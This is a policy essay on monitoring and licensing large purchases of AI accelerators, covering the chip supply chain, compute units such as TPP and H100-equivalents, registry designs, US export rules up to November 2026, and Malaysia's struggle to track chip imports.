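# Monitoring and Limiting Large Purchases of AI Chips, and Whether Buyers Move to Less Monitored Suppliers

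## How AI accelerators are bought, counted and rented

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. Companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, and the computing capacity they supply ("compute") is one of the main inputs to an advanced AI system, along with data and algorithms. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China. Governments and researchers have also proposed recording large purchases, making sellers report them, or requiring permission for them. Critics answer that buyers will split their orders, smuggle chips, rent abroad or turn to other suppliers, so the activity will continue where it is harder to monitor.

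Much of that disagreement depends on how the trade works. An accelerator's seller, owner and user are often three different companies, so a government that monitors one may learn little about the other two.

### From the designer to the renting customer

Nvidia designs its accelerators but has no factory of its own, so it orders them from a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs (for Nvidia, mainly TSMC in Taiwan). The foundry knows who placed the order but has no particular reason to know who will end up with the chips. Sometimes the designer orders through another firm. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip production and ownership, Broadcom handles the TPU's physical design, places the orders with TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google.

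Next a packager joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps it supplied with data. Packagers, too, deal with designers and not with buyers. That is worth something to a government all the same, because a buyer that cannot get Nvidia's chips could commission its own. Under US rules, foundries and packagers must presume that an advanced chip falls under export control if its designer lacks approved or authorised status. A rule of November 2026 narrowed the ways of rebutting that presumption, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls.)

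The accelerator then goes into a server, often with seven others, or into a rack of 72 in Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia builds some of these machines itself, but apparently not most, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell the rest. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that complete H100 servers packaged by Nvidia brought in about 20% of the company's data-centre revenue.

Nvidia can lose direct contact with the buyer when its chips are sold through other companies. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to US securities regulators for the quarter to 26 April, separates direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy through direct customers. The direct customers include server makers, distributors and system integrators (firms that put together whole installations), as well as some cloud companies and AI developers. Three direct customers,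 any of which may have been buying for others, accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of revenue, more than half in total. A distributor further down the chain knows which company it sells to, but has to ask to find out who that company's customer is.

Nvidia's revenue figures also don't show where its chips are running. Nvidia sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan, home to many contract server makers, brought in $12.0 billion that quarter, but this figure doesn't show how much hardware is running in Taiwan. Nvidia must have some idea of where the machines go, because it attributes about half of its data-centre revenue to the largest cloud and internet companies and the rest to everyone else, but this is far less detailed than a list of who holds the chips.

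Data-centre owners do know what chips they hold, and a few of them hold most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Regulators use the term "remote access" for using accelerators in someone else's data centre over a network, with no transfer of chips. The chips' owner is usually the only company in the supply chain that deals with the user, and sometimes even the owner does not, because an intermediary can rent capacity and then rent it out to others. Nvidia and the server maker know nothing about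 the user unless someone tells them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November 2026 rule, BIS therefore expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks. These checks are the data centre's efforts to establish who its customers are, who owns them and what they will do with the product.

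### Why so few firms make them

The case for using purchases as a point of control is that chips, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, can't be copied. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) also argue that large AI installations are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, that sellers can deny buyers access to physical hardware, and that officials can measure and verify its quantity. They add that the supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the supply of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

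A newcomer would need access to all of these at once, and money alone does not buy it quickly. Sastry and colleagues call the supply highly inelastic, meaning that output responds slowly to higher prices. Other inputs can be scarcer than the processor itself. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the output of AI chips, so a firm with a good design and a willing foundry could still have had to wait.

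As a result, there are few sellers. Voronoi's *Ranked: The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a secondary source, attributes to Nvidia 65.5% of the compute that five leading makers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google came next, then AMD and Amazon, and Huawei supplied about 3%. A government with authority over the four American companies and their suppliers could in principle see the first transfer of nearly all the chips that Huawei did not supply. This makes controlling purchases attractive, but its reach is limited because a chip can change owners afterwards, or stay where it is and serve a new tenant every month.

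Some chips hardly enter the market. Most of Google's TPUs have gone from Broadcom to Google, which has kept them, although Epoch AI (2026) notes that Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

### Measuring compute

A rule about "large" purchases needs a unit, and the number of chips is a poor one because chips differ so much in speed. US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP. To find it, take the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and multiply by the bit length of each operation (the number of binary digits in the values it works on). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's specification as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. These are "dense" operations, a count that leaves out the shortcut of skipping zeros. So:

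TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or roughly 15,800.

Multiplying by bit length makes TPP depend little on the choice of number format. A chip typically performs about half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, but each 16-bit operation counts twice as much.

Researchers more often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The seventh-generation TPU's peak rate is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of these TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

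Both units are based on paper specifications, and real performance can differ. For example, the main advantage of Nvidia's H200 over the H100 is its larger memory (141 gigabytes against 80), which neither unit counts.

The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre provides certain foreign companies with a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP. At 15,832 TPP each, that is about 758 H100s, a reasonable example of a small cluster. The chips alone would cost about $19 million at the average price of $25,000 implied by Nvidia's sales figures. About 330 of the newest TPUs in the example above would provide the same TPP.

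A frontier training cluster, on which a leading developer trains its newest model, is far larger, and its size is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That averages at most 1.3 million per company for research, training and serving customers combined. A single training cluster is part of that total, which suggests that it has hundreds of thousands.

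World sales of AI chips in 2026 come to roughly 33 million H100-equivalents if growth continues at its recent rate, compared with about 20 million in all the years up to the end of 2025. This estimate starts from the shipments in Voronoi's ranking, which add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025, and applies Epoch AI's finding that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It could easily be off by several million, but the suppliers' own quarterly figures are consistent with it. Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter, and Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 110% from a year earlier. A cluster of 758 H100s would be about 1/44,000 of the estimated sales for 2026.

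### Four kinds of control

Proposals to "control" chip purchases differ a great deal in what they ask of a buyer. Suppose a company wants 2,000 H100s.

Under a recording rule, the seller enters the sale in a chip registry, an official record of who holds which accelerators and where. Owners update the registry at each later transfer. Under a reporting rule with a threshold of, say, 1,000 chips, someone has to notify the government because the order is above that quantity. Smaller orders don't have to be reported under this rule. The company gets its chips under either rule.

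Above a licensing threshold, a sale cannot go ahead until the government permits it, and the government may refuse or attach conditions. Nvidia reports that from February 2026 the US government licensed small shipments of H200s to specific customers in China, on condition that the chips first pass an inspection in the United States. These licenses applied to named buyers rather than to purchases above a set quantity. Nvidia had earned nothing from them by the time of its April-quarter report. A prohibition bans the sale, with no option to apply for permission.

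A buyer who must register or report a purchase loses some privacy and perhaps some time, but one who needs a licence may be refused the chips. Buyers are therefore probably less inclined to go elsewhere to avoid registration or reporting than to avoid licensing, although a buyer with something to hide may not see much difference.

### Displacement

In the literature on controls, "displacement" means that activity a control stops in one place or channel reappears in another. Accelerator buyers can go elsewhere in at least these ways, and a determined buyer can combine them.

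- Another seller. The buyer goes to a different maker, such as Huawei, or to a broker with stock to resell.
- Another country. The buyer has the chips delivered where the control does not apply, or a front company there takes delivery and sends them on. The second is diversion, delivery to a user or place other than the one declared. BIS cited that risk in November 2026 when it added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.
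- Another product. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China as versions that complied with the first US limits. After the government banned both in October 2023, Nvidia began shipping the much weaker H20 in February 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that it made up about 13% of the company's compute revenue until a ban in April 2025.
- Renting instead of buying. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the user, as the law firm WilmerHale recalls in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The agency now presents its November rule, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as a way to stop circumvention through data centres in third countries.
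- Smaller orders. With a threshold of 1,000, five subsidiaries that order 400 chips each obtain the same 2,000 and report nothing. This is structuring.

Several of these, including sales of the H20 and the rental contracts, are legal or were at the time. Displacement therefore includes legal choices as well as evasion, and how much of it happens is an empirical question.

### Two different aims

Whether displacement defeats a control depends on the control's purpose. A control may aim to limit what some actors can do by keeping compute from them, or to establish who holds compute. Sastry and colleagues distinguish these aims. They discuss a chip registry and compulsory reporting under "visibility", and treat steering compute towards some uses ("allocation") and enforcing prohibitions as separate capacities.

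The same policy can succeed at one of the two aims and fail at the other. Suppose sellers already report all large orders, and a new licensing rule then blocks orders for 1,000 H100s. The buyers still get 600 through brokers who report nothing. The rule has partly succeeded in limiting the buyers' compute, since they have 400 fewer chips than they ordered. But the government now knows less about where chips are, because it knew about the 1,000 on order and cannot locate the 600 the buyers obtained. Officials would learn a great deal from a registry that everyone obeyed, but it would not reduce the number of chips any buyer has.

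Renting makes the second aim harder to state and to achieve. A perfect register of chip owners would include Microsoft and Oracle but not OpenAI, which rents their machines. Identifying who could train a dangerous model therefore requires records of tenants as well as owners.

For now, outsiders have to use revenue, prices and press reports to estimate even the total number of accelerators sold. For most of the estimates in Epoch AI's sales data, the upper end of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the lower end. Even for Nvidia, the chip company that discloses the most, Epoch AI's model estimated shipments of 2.54 million Blackwell accelerators up to October 2025, excluding China, while Nvidia's chief executive gave a figure that works out at 3 million.

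## The case for recording and reporting large purchases

If companies had to record every large sale of accelerators, governments could replace estimates like these with counts. The main argument for recording is that it requires little of buyers. A company that wants 2,000 H100s for ordinary purposes has no good reason to pay a smuggler's markup or settle for a worse chip to keep its name off a list. Records should therefore cover most of the market, and the few buyers who go out of their way to avoid them are likely to be ones a government would want to know about.

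Sastry and colleagues point out that officials cannot penalise a developer for breaking a safety law unless they know it did so. The paper also cites the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of the Soviet arsenal created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. Countries that can see each other's compute may have less to fear, although the paper acknowledges that openness could speed up a race in some cases.

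Officials also need records to measure the displacement rate. Suppose a licensing rule cuts recorded sales to a country by 100,000 chips. To find out whether 10,000 or 90,000 of those chips still arrive by another route, they need to know where chips were going before the rule and where they are going now.

*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a 2024 study by the AI governance research group Convergence Analysis, argues that a registry would not by itself reduce innovation because it would not forbid anything. The group also predicts that smuggling would fall immediately. That prediction is plausible, since a smuggler would need a registered owner willing to answer for the missing chips.

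According to the same study, a registry would make restrictive policies, such as limits on an organisation's compute, easier to introduce later. Some people want a registry for that reason. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list a global registry among the tools for a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would stop training runs above a set size. A buyer who expects limits to follow has a reason to stay off the list from the start. Nobody knows how many buyers think this way, and the number presumably depends on how much they trust the government concerned. Still, this concern weakens the claim that recording gives honest buyers no reason to leave.

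### Following a chip through a registry

The published designs share most of their steps, so it is possible to follow a batch of 2,000 H100s through them.

Recording purchases starts at the foundry, where each chip needs a unique number that is hard to copy or remove. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a "chip owner directory" that links each number to an owner. Sastry and colleagues mention that a physically unclonable function, which acts as a fingerprint for an individual device, could help resist forgery, though they consider it an open question how to do this cheaply and reliably.

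The foundry also reports how many chips it made, so officials have a total to check all later entries against. Shavit thinks this part may be relatively straightforward. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, the range that efficient AI chips need. Inspectors could film the key machines continuously, as in the oversight of nuclear fuel. Sastry and colleagues think a secret factory for unrecorded "ghost chips" is unlikely because state-of-the-art chips are so hard to make. An existing foundry could still under-report, so they suggest putting instruments on the production line and checking for undeclared purchases of materials.

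Packaging happens at more sites than fabrication, so a few hundred processors from our batch could go missing on the way. Shavit proposes a chain of custody in which each holder signs for the chips, and the last to have signed is responsible for any that disappear.

The seller then records the first sale by entering the chip numbers, the buyer and the date. If a server maker or distributor stands between Nvidia and the final owner, it makes its own entry when it resells the machines. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), a non-profit's response to a proposed US rule, would have chipmakers report large purchases along with know-your-customer information, and would have US companies that own large clusters report what they buy. Having two reports of the same sale makes discrepancies easy to spot. If the distributor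 reports delivering 2,000 chips and the buyer reports receiving 1,600, officials know that 400 are unaccounted for and whom to ask about them.

The registry now holds names, which raises privacy objections. Sastry and colleagues take these seriously, including the danger that a corrupt or oppressive government would misuse the list. They also note that governments already track many private transactions. For example, a US business that receives more than $10,000 in cash has to report it. A single H100 costs about $25,000, so a rule that covered every chip would catch some individuals and small laboratories. Shavit would exempt individuals as long as they buy only a small fraction of the chips. Most chips go to data-centre operators, who already keep inventories. The exemption seems right to me on privacy grounds, but any minimum purchase size gives buyers a reason to split their orders.

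Resale is the weakest step. The Future of Life Institute worries that leading companies replace their chips so quickly that large numbers of used ones will pass to untracked buyers. These sales can happen without Nvidia or its distributors. The seller stays responsible for the chips until the transfer is recorded, so an established company will want to report it, but a shell company that plans to dissolve soon will have no reason to.

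The data centre that houses the chips reports their location. Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, it would list the chip models, the number of each and their combined computing power, and promptly report any large addition. A declared address is unverified, and some proposals go further than a registry by calling for chips that help to verify their own location.

Finally, chips wear out. Owners have to report this, or the registry will slowly fill with chips that no longer work, but an owner could also falsely report a chip as broken to hide that it is now in another country. Shavit would have officials investigate when one owner reports a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition. Officials could also ask owners for the remains of chips they report as broken.

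### What an audit can find

Shavit would keep the directory accurate through random inspections, and the arithmetic is kind to inspectors. Suppose an owner has registered 100,000 chips and secretly sold 1% of them. Inspectors draw *n* chips at random from the register and ask to see each one. The chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 95% when *n* is 300. If 5% of the chips are gone, about 60 checks give the same confidence, and if 0.1% are gone it takes about 3,000. The number of checks depends on the missing share and hardly at all on how many chips the owner has.

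A few hundred checks at each of the largest owners might be manageable, which partly answers the complaint that the responsible agencies are too small. Convergence Analysis calls BIS severely underfunded and notes that a president typically cannot give it more money without Congress. Small thefts from many owners would be much harder to catch, as would an owner who can forge the numbers on the chips.

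Random checks also cannot find a chip that was never registered. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. He concluded that the system could not detect training runs small enough to be done on these untracked chips.

The stock is far larger now. On the estimates in the previous section, about 53 million H100-equivalents will have been sold by the end of 2026. If a registry covered all new chips from January 2027, and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the older chips would make up about 39% of all compute ever sold by the end of 2027 and 16% by the end of 2028. Their share would shrink quickly, but 53 million H100-equivalents would still be a lot of compute. The sensible remedy is an opening inventory of the chips that owners already hold. The five companies that own most of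 the world's compute could file theirs quickly. Other owners would take longer, and the chips that smugglers have already moved would probably never appear.

### Where the designs differ

The designs have different purposes. Shavit wants a list for selecting chips to inspect, so that governments can verify what the chips' owners trained. Sastry and colleagues want to know who has compute and to assign liability for diversion, while Convergence Analysis focuses more on enforcing US export controls. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that rival governments have signed an agreement and may try to cheat.

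| Design | What goes on record | Who reports | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | The owner of each data-centre AI chip, worldwide | Foundries, then each holder | Random inspection of chips |
| Sastry and colleagues | International transfers of new, cutting-edge chips | Producers, sellers and resellers | Audit of the ledger |
| Convergence Analysis | Chips at manufacture and each later transfer | US vendors first, then holders abroad | Loss of access to US suppliers |
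| Future of Life Institute | Large clusters in the United States and the chips in them | Chipmakers, buyers and data centres | Comparison of the separate reports |
| Scher and Thiergart | Where AI chips are, and what data centres do with them | Governments and data centres | Inspectors, cameras and repeated computations |

One disagreement is about how far the law can reach. Convergence Analysis thinks registration at manufacture would need the cooperation of only two or three American vendors, because Nvidia and AMD made over 95% of sales when it wrote. (TPU sales to outside customers would add one or two more.) Later transfers would be harder to cover, because the United States has no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. It would have to extend its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology, and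 threaten to cut off companies that don't comply. Convergence Analysis expects allies to object to this as overreach. The difficulty of covering later transfers is a serious problem for the whole idea, because diversion mostly happens after the first sale.

Scher and Thiergart also favour tracking chips rather than the data centres that house them. A government may not find a hidden data centre, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Improved methods of distributed training will let several data centres work together as one, so ten modest sites might each look harmless to a government that tracks data centres.

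But a chip register can't show what anyone is doing with the chips, so Scher and Thiergart would also keep a log of chip activity inside the data centre. The log is meant to account for enough chip time that too little remains for a forbidden training run. For example, 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million, if the chips reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. If the operator can prove that it used 60 million chip-hours for permitted work, the remaining 12 million are about a sixth of what that training run would take. But six such data centres would together have enough left over for the run, so the inspectors must check all of them.

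Proving how an operator used those hours is the difficult part. One method is to repeat a sample of the computations on machines that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". It also brings inspectors close to trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues warn that even a simple record of clusters and their users would attract spies. Regulators' staff may also later work for a competitor. A register of chip numbers and owners is much less sensitive. Outsiders already publish rough estimates of what the largest companies hold, and a confidential count would be more precise without exposing any company's methods.

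### The American reporting proposal of 2024

The United States came closest to compulsory reporting with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power to the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

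It defined a cluster as machines that were in a single data centre, connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, and theoretically capable of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The definition did not specify a number format, so the threshold comes to about 50,500 H100s at the chip's 8-bit speed or about 101,000 at its 16-bit speed. Even the lower figure means more than $1.2 billion of accelerators, so few companies could have reached it by accident. It is also 67 times the quantity at which the rental rule of November 2026 requires a licence.

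In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would report their relevant activities during the quarter and those they planned for the next six months. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to report, including on the results of their safety tests.

The Future of Life Institute supported the proposal but also wanted a register of the individual chips in each cluster. In a footnote, it suggested that the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second might be too high. A cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training at which the order required reports on a model, in under 12 days. A cluster a tenth of the size could do the same in about four months, and its owner would not have to report the hardware. The Institute therefore suggested a threshold of 10¹⁹, or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 H100s.

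BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the quarterly reports never began. They might have shown whether companies build smaller clusters, or build abroad, to avoid a rule that only requires them to report. BIS returned to regular reporting in November 2026, with monthly reports under its new export rule, but that rule also restricts what companies may do, so it won't show the effect of reporting alone.

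### Malaysia's missing import records

Malaysia has tried to police the movement of AI chips without first recording who has them. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a trade ministry statement of 14 July, immediately required permits for US-origin chips that leave or pass through Malaysia. The ministry used a catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that requires exporters to give at least 30 days' notice if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse the goods.

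The permit covers exports but not imports. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani acknowledged that some companies had rented data-centre space, imported GPUs (the type of processor that includes Nvidia's accelerators) legally, and then shipped them abroad. A company smuggling chips this way doesn't apply for a permit. To notice, officials would have to open the right crate or know that a company that imported, say, 2,000 chips last year no longer has them, and they couldn't know that because they had no record of imports.

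On 1 December 2026, two weeks after the new US rule took effect, the Malaysian minister told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times as *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked Washington for a list of the importers so that officials could create registry records and check whether the equipment later went elsewhere. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* adds that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers.

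This is a very strong argument for a registry. A country has a permit rule and seems willing to enforce it, but can't because it lacks a list that several private companies could compile together. The US list may help less than the minister hopes, though, because Nvidia's records may name only a server maker or distributor. Licence applications under the new US rule should identify buyers of future shipments, but they won't cover chips that arrived earlier.

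Malaysia now plans to collect the information itself. Reuters's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November the minister described a law to monitor data centres and their chips. According to Tom's Hardware, operators would disclose how many GPUs they import, how much electricity they use, where their sites are, and who the operators and very large customers are. The government would monitor data centres throughout their lives, not only when approving them. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the government expects to bring the bill to parliament in 2027.

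Some operators won't know all the answers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in the same report, said that most are bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients. He added that colocation operators, which provide the building and power for other companies' machines, may not know who ultimately uses the compute. He recommended a secure and confidential reporting channel. A law can override confidentiality agreements, but operators still couldn't report information they don't have, so the owners of the machines would need to file too.

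Staffing seems less of an obstacle in Malaysia than for a worldwide registry. By the minister's count, Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are operating, and inspectors could visit that many. Political will may be harder to find than inspectors, because data centres accounted for 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved between January and September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), and the government has been reassuring operators that their projects can go ahead.

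### Why electricity use cannot confirm the count

The planned law covers both chip counts and electricity consumption, presumably so that officials can compare them. AI accelerators use a lot of power, so a site is worth inspecting if its operator reports 10,000 of them but it uses almost no electricity. However, meter readings are a poor way to count chips, for reasons that Tom's Hardware explains.

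Nvidia rates the H100 and H200 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, and real consumption varies with the work. The servers also contain ordinary processors, memory, storage and networking equipment. Cooling and other losses come on top, in proportions that differ from site to site. (Engineers express this last part as power usage effectiveness, the total power a site draws divided by the power that reaches its computers.)

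To see how much this matters, suppose a data centre draws 10 megawatts and contains only H100s. Assume that the chips run at 60% to 90% of their rated power, the other equipment adds 30% to 60%, and the power usage effectiveness is between 1.2 and 1.5. These assumptions are illustrative but not extreme.

Lowest draw per chip: 0.7 kW × 0.6 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 0.66 kW

Highest draw per chip: 0.7 kW × 0.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 ≈ 1.51 kW

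The same 10-megawatt draw could therefore come from about 15,300 H100s or about 6,600. If the operator declared 10,000 and secretly exported 2,000, it could keep its power use unchanged by running the remaining chips harder or plugging in other servers. A low reading is also weak evidence that chips are missing, because chips can wait months between delivery and installation.

Inspectors could narrow the range if they knew the chip models, the server designs and the building's efficiency, but collecting those details would be most of the work of a physical inventory. Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable verification needs such an inventory, or some way of tracking individual processors. The minister had not said whether the law would require models and serial numbers or provide for on-site inspections. Another part of the plan, which would charge operators for all the power capacity they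 reserve, whether or not they use it, might do more against sham data centres. An operator that reserved 100 megawatts and used 50 would pay for all 100, which would make it expensive to keep an empty building as a cover.

The disclosure duty also has a gap that inspections will not close. Johari said in November that the duty will apply only to GPUs subject to US export controls. An operator that replaced Nvidia's chips with Huawei's could therefore drop out of the chip count without breaking any rule. Officials would see fewer controlled chips but would not know whether the country had less compute or had only switched suppliers.

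## The case for requiring permission above a set quantity

With a registry, officials would learn about a worrying purchase but have no power to stop it. Supporters of licensing want officials to have that power, and most would apply it only to companies that order many thousands of accelerators, not to those that order a few hundred.

The argument for a threshold is that quantity is a fair proxy for danger. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours if the chips reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. That would take a company with 20,000 H100s about two weeks but a company with 200 four years, so officials lose little by ignoring the smaller company.

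A threshold also limits the number of cases. The estimated 33 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026 could fill at most about 19,400 orders above 1,700 H100s. If the five largest owners buy 71% of new chips, the same share they held of existing ones, all other buyers could place at most about 5,600 of these orders. The true number must be much lower, since many buyers order far more than the minimum. An underfunded agency might be able to review that many orders, but it could not examine every sale of a single server.

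The number of chips someone buys is an imperfect proxy for the harm they could do. Running or adapting an existing model takes far less compute than training one, so a small buyer could download a capable model and do harm with too few chips to reach any threshold of this kind. Licensing by quantity mainly affects who can build the most capable systems.

The US government wrote three versions of this requirement in less than two years. It never enforced the first and withdrew the second while it was still a draft. The third has been in force only since 19 November 2026.

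### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. The rule also covered the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. Exceptions removed most buyers from the requirement, and BIS presented them as a way to ease exports to destinations that raise no national security concerns.

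How much a company could buy depended mostly on its country. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, compares the system to Allied rationing in the First World War. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, had almost unrestricted access. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo had none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, were each capped at about 50,000 H100s, or roughly 790 million TPP.

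According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), each final recipient in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence, in any number of shipments. That is about 1,700 H100s, which would cost about $42 million, so the exemption for small buyers also covered companies with large AI budgets.

Above that quantity, a buyer had to apply for a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume in favour of approval until the country reached its cap. According to a BIS FAQ, chips approved under a licence would count against the host country's allocation. Buyers in the same country therefore competed for that allocation, and a Polish hospital group with an innocent plan could have lost its chips to a Polish bank that applied a month earlier. Exempt orders needed no licence, so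 they apparently used up none of the allocation. A hundred companies that each bought 1,700 H100s would have brought 170,000 into a country whose cap was 50,000.

Large operators could avoid the national cap by becoming a "validated end user", a company that BIS vets once and then allows to build without a licence for each shipment. Companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could obtain a universal authorisation. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and those countries, and could place no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. Companies from the middle group could apply for a national authorisation, which had its own allocation. Hughes Hubbard & Reed put that allocation at more than six times what the rule otherwise allowed the company's entire country. In exchange, the company faced a stricter compliance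 programme and close scrutiny of any business with embargoed countries.

The design therefore did what supporters of licensing ask for: it exempted small buyers and concentrated on large ones. But the national caps also limited how much compute a country could have, however trustworthy its buyers, so a company's chances of getting chips depended on what other buyers in the country ordered as well as on its own conduct.

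Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out how buyers would respond. The older controls stayed in place, including licence requirements for China, most of the Middle East and companies anywhere with a Chinese parent, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS did not formally remove the Diffusion Rule until November 2026.

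### The draft of March 2026

A US draft of March 2026 still treated orders differently by size but dropped the allowance that buyers could purchase without permission. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300 chips, Nvidia's newer Blackwell product, would have gone through a light review. For orders of 200,000 chips or more, governments would have settled the terms. Orders in between would presumably have required an ordinary licence application.

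The upper threshold was about 682,000 H100s, or 2% of estimated world sales for 2026, which is the size of a national project or a leading developer's main site. Dealing with the host government makes some sense at that size, since only a government can promise to police the site and its surroundings for years. The lower threshold, about 3,400 H100s, was higher than the Diffusion Rule's exemption of 1,700, but even the smallest buyer would have needed some form of approval.

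The administration withdrew the draft the same month, so it offers a design to compare and no evidence about buyers.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule now in force applies its quantity threshold to the compute that a data centre provides to particular customers, not to the size of an order. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but BIS can still revise it after reading public comments.

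BIS was responding to the growth of overseas rental by Chinese companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips after BIS tightened controls on China.

The rule concerns companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. These are called "restricted companies" here. Suppose, for example, that a data-centre operator in Malaysia orders 2,000 H100s from a server maker.

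The destination alone creates a licence requirement, as it would for Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that officials will consider how well the country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. This requirement has no minimum quantity, which is hard to reconcile with the argument for leaving small buyers alone. An Indonesian university that wanted eight H100s would have been exempt under the Diffusion Rule but now needs a licence, unless one of the few remaining exceptions applies.

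If the Malaysian operator belongs to an American company, the server maker can ship without a destination licence but has to report the transaction to BIS. National Law Review gives the deadline as the first business day of the following month. The report names the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns the reporting duty to the American recipient, but Greenberg Traurig and Morrison Foerster both assign it to the supplier.)

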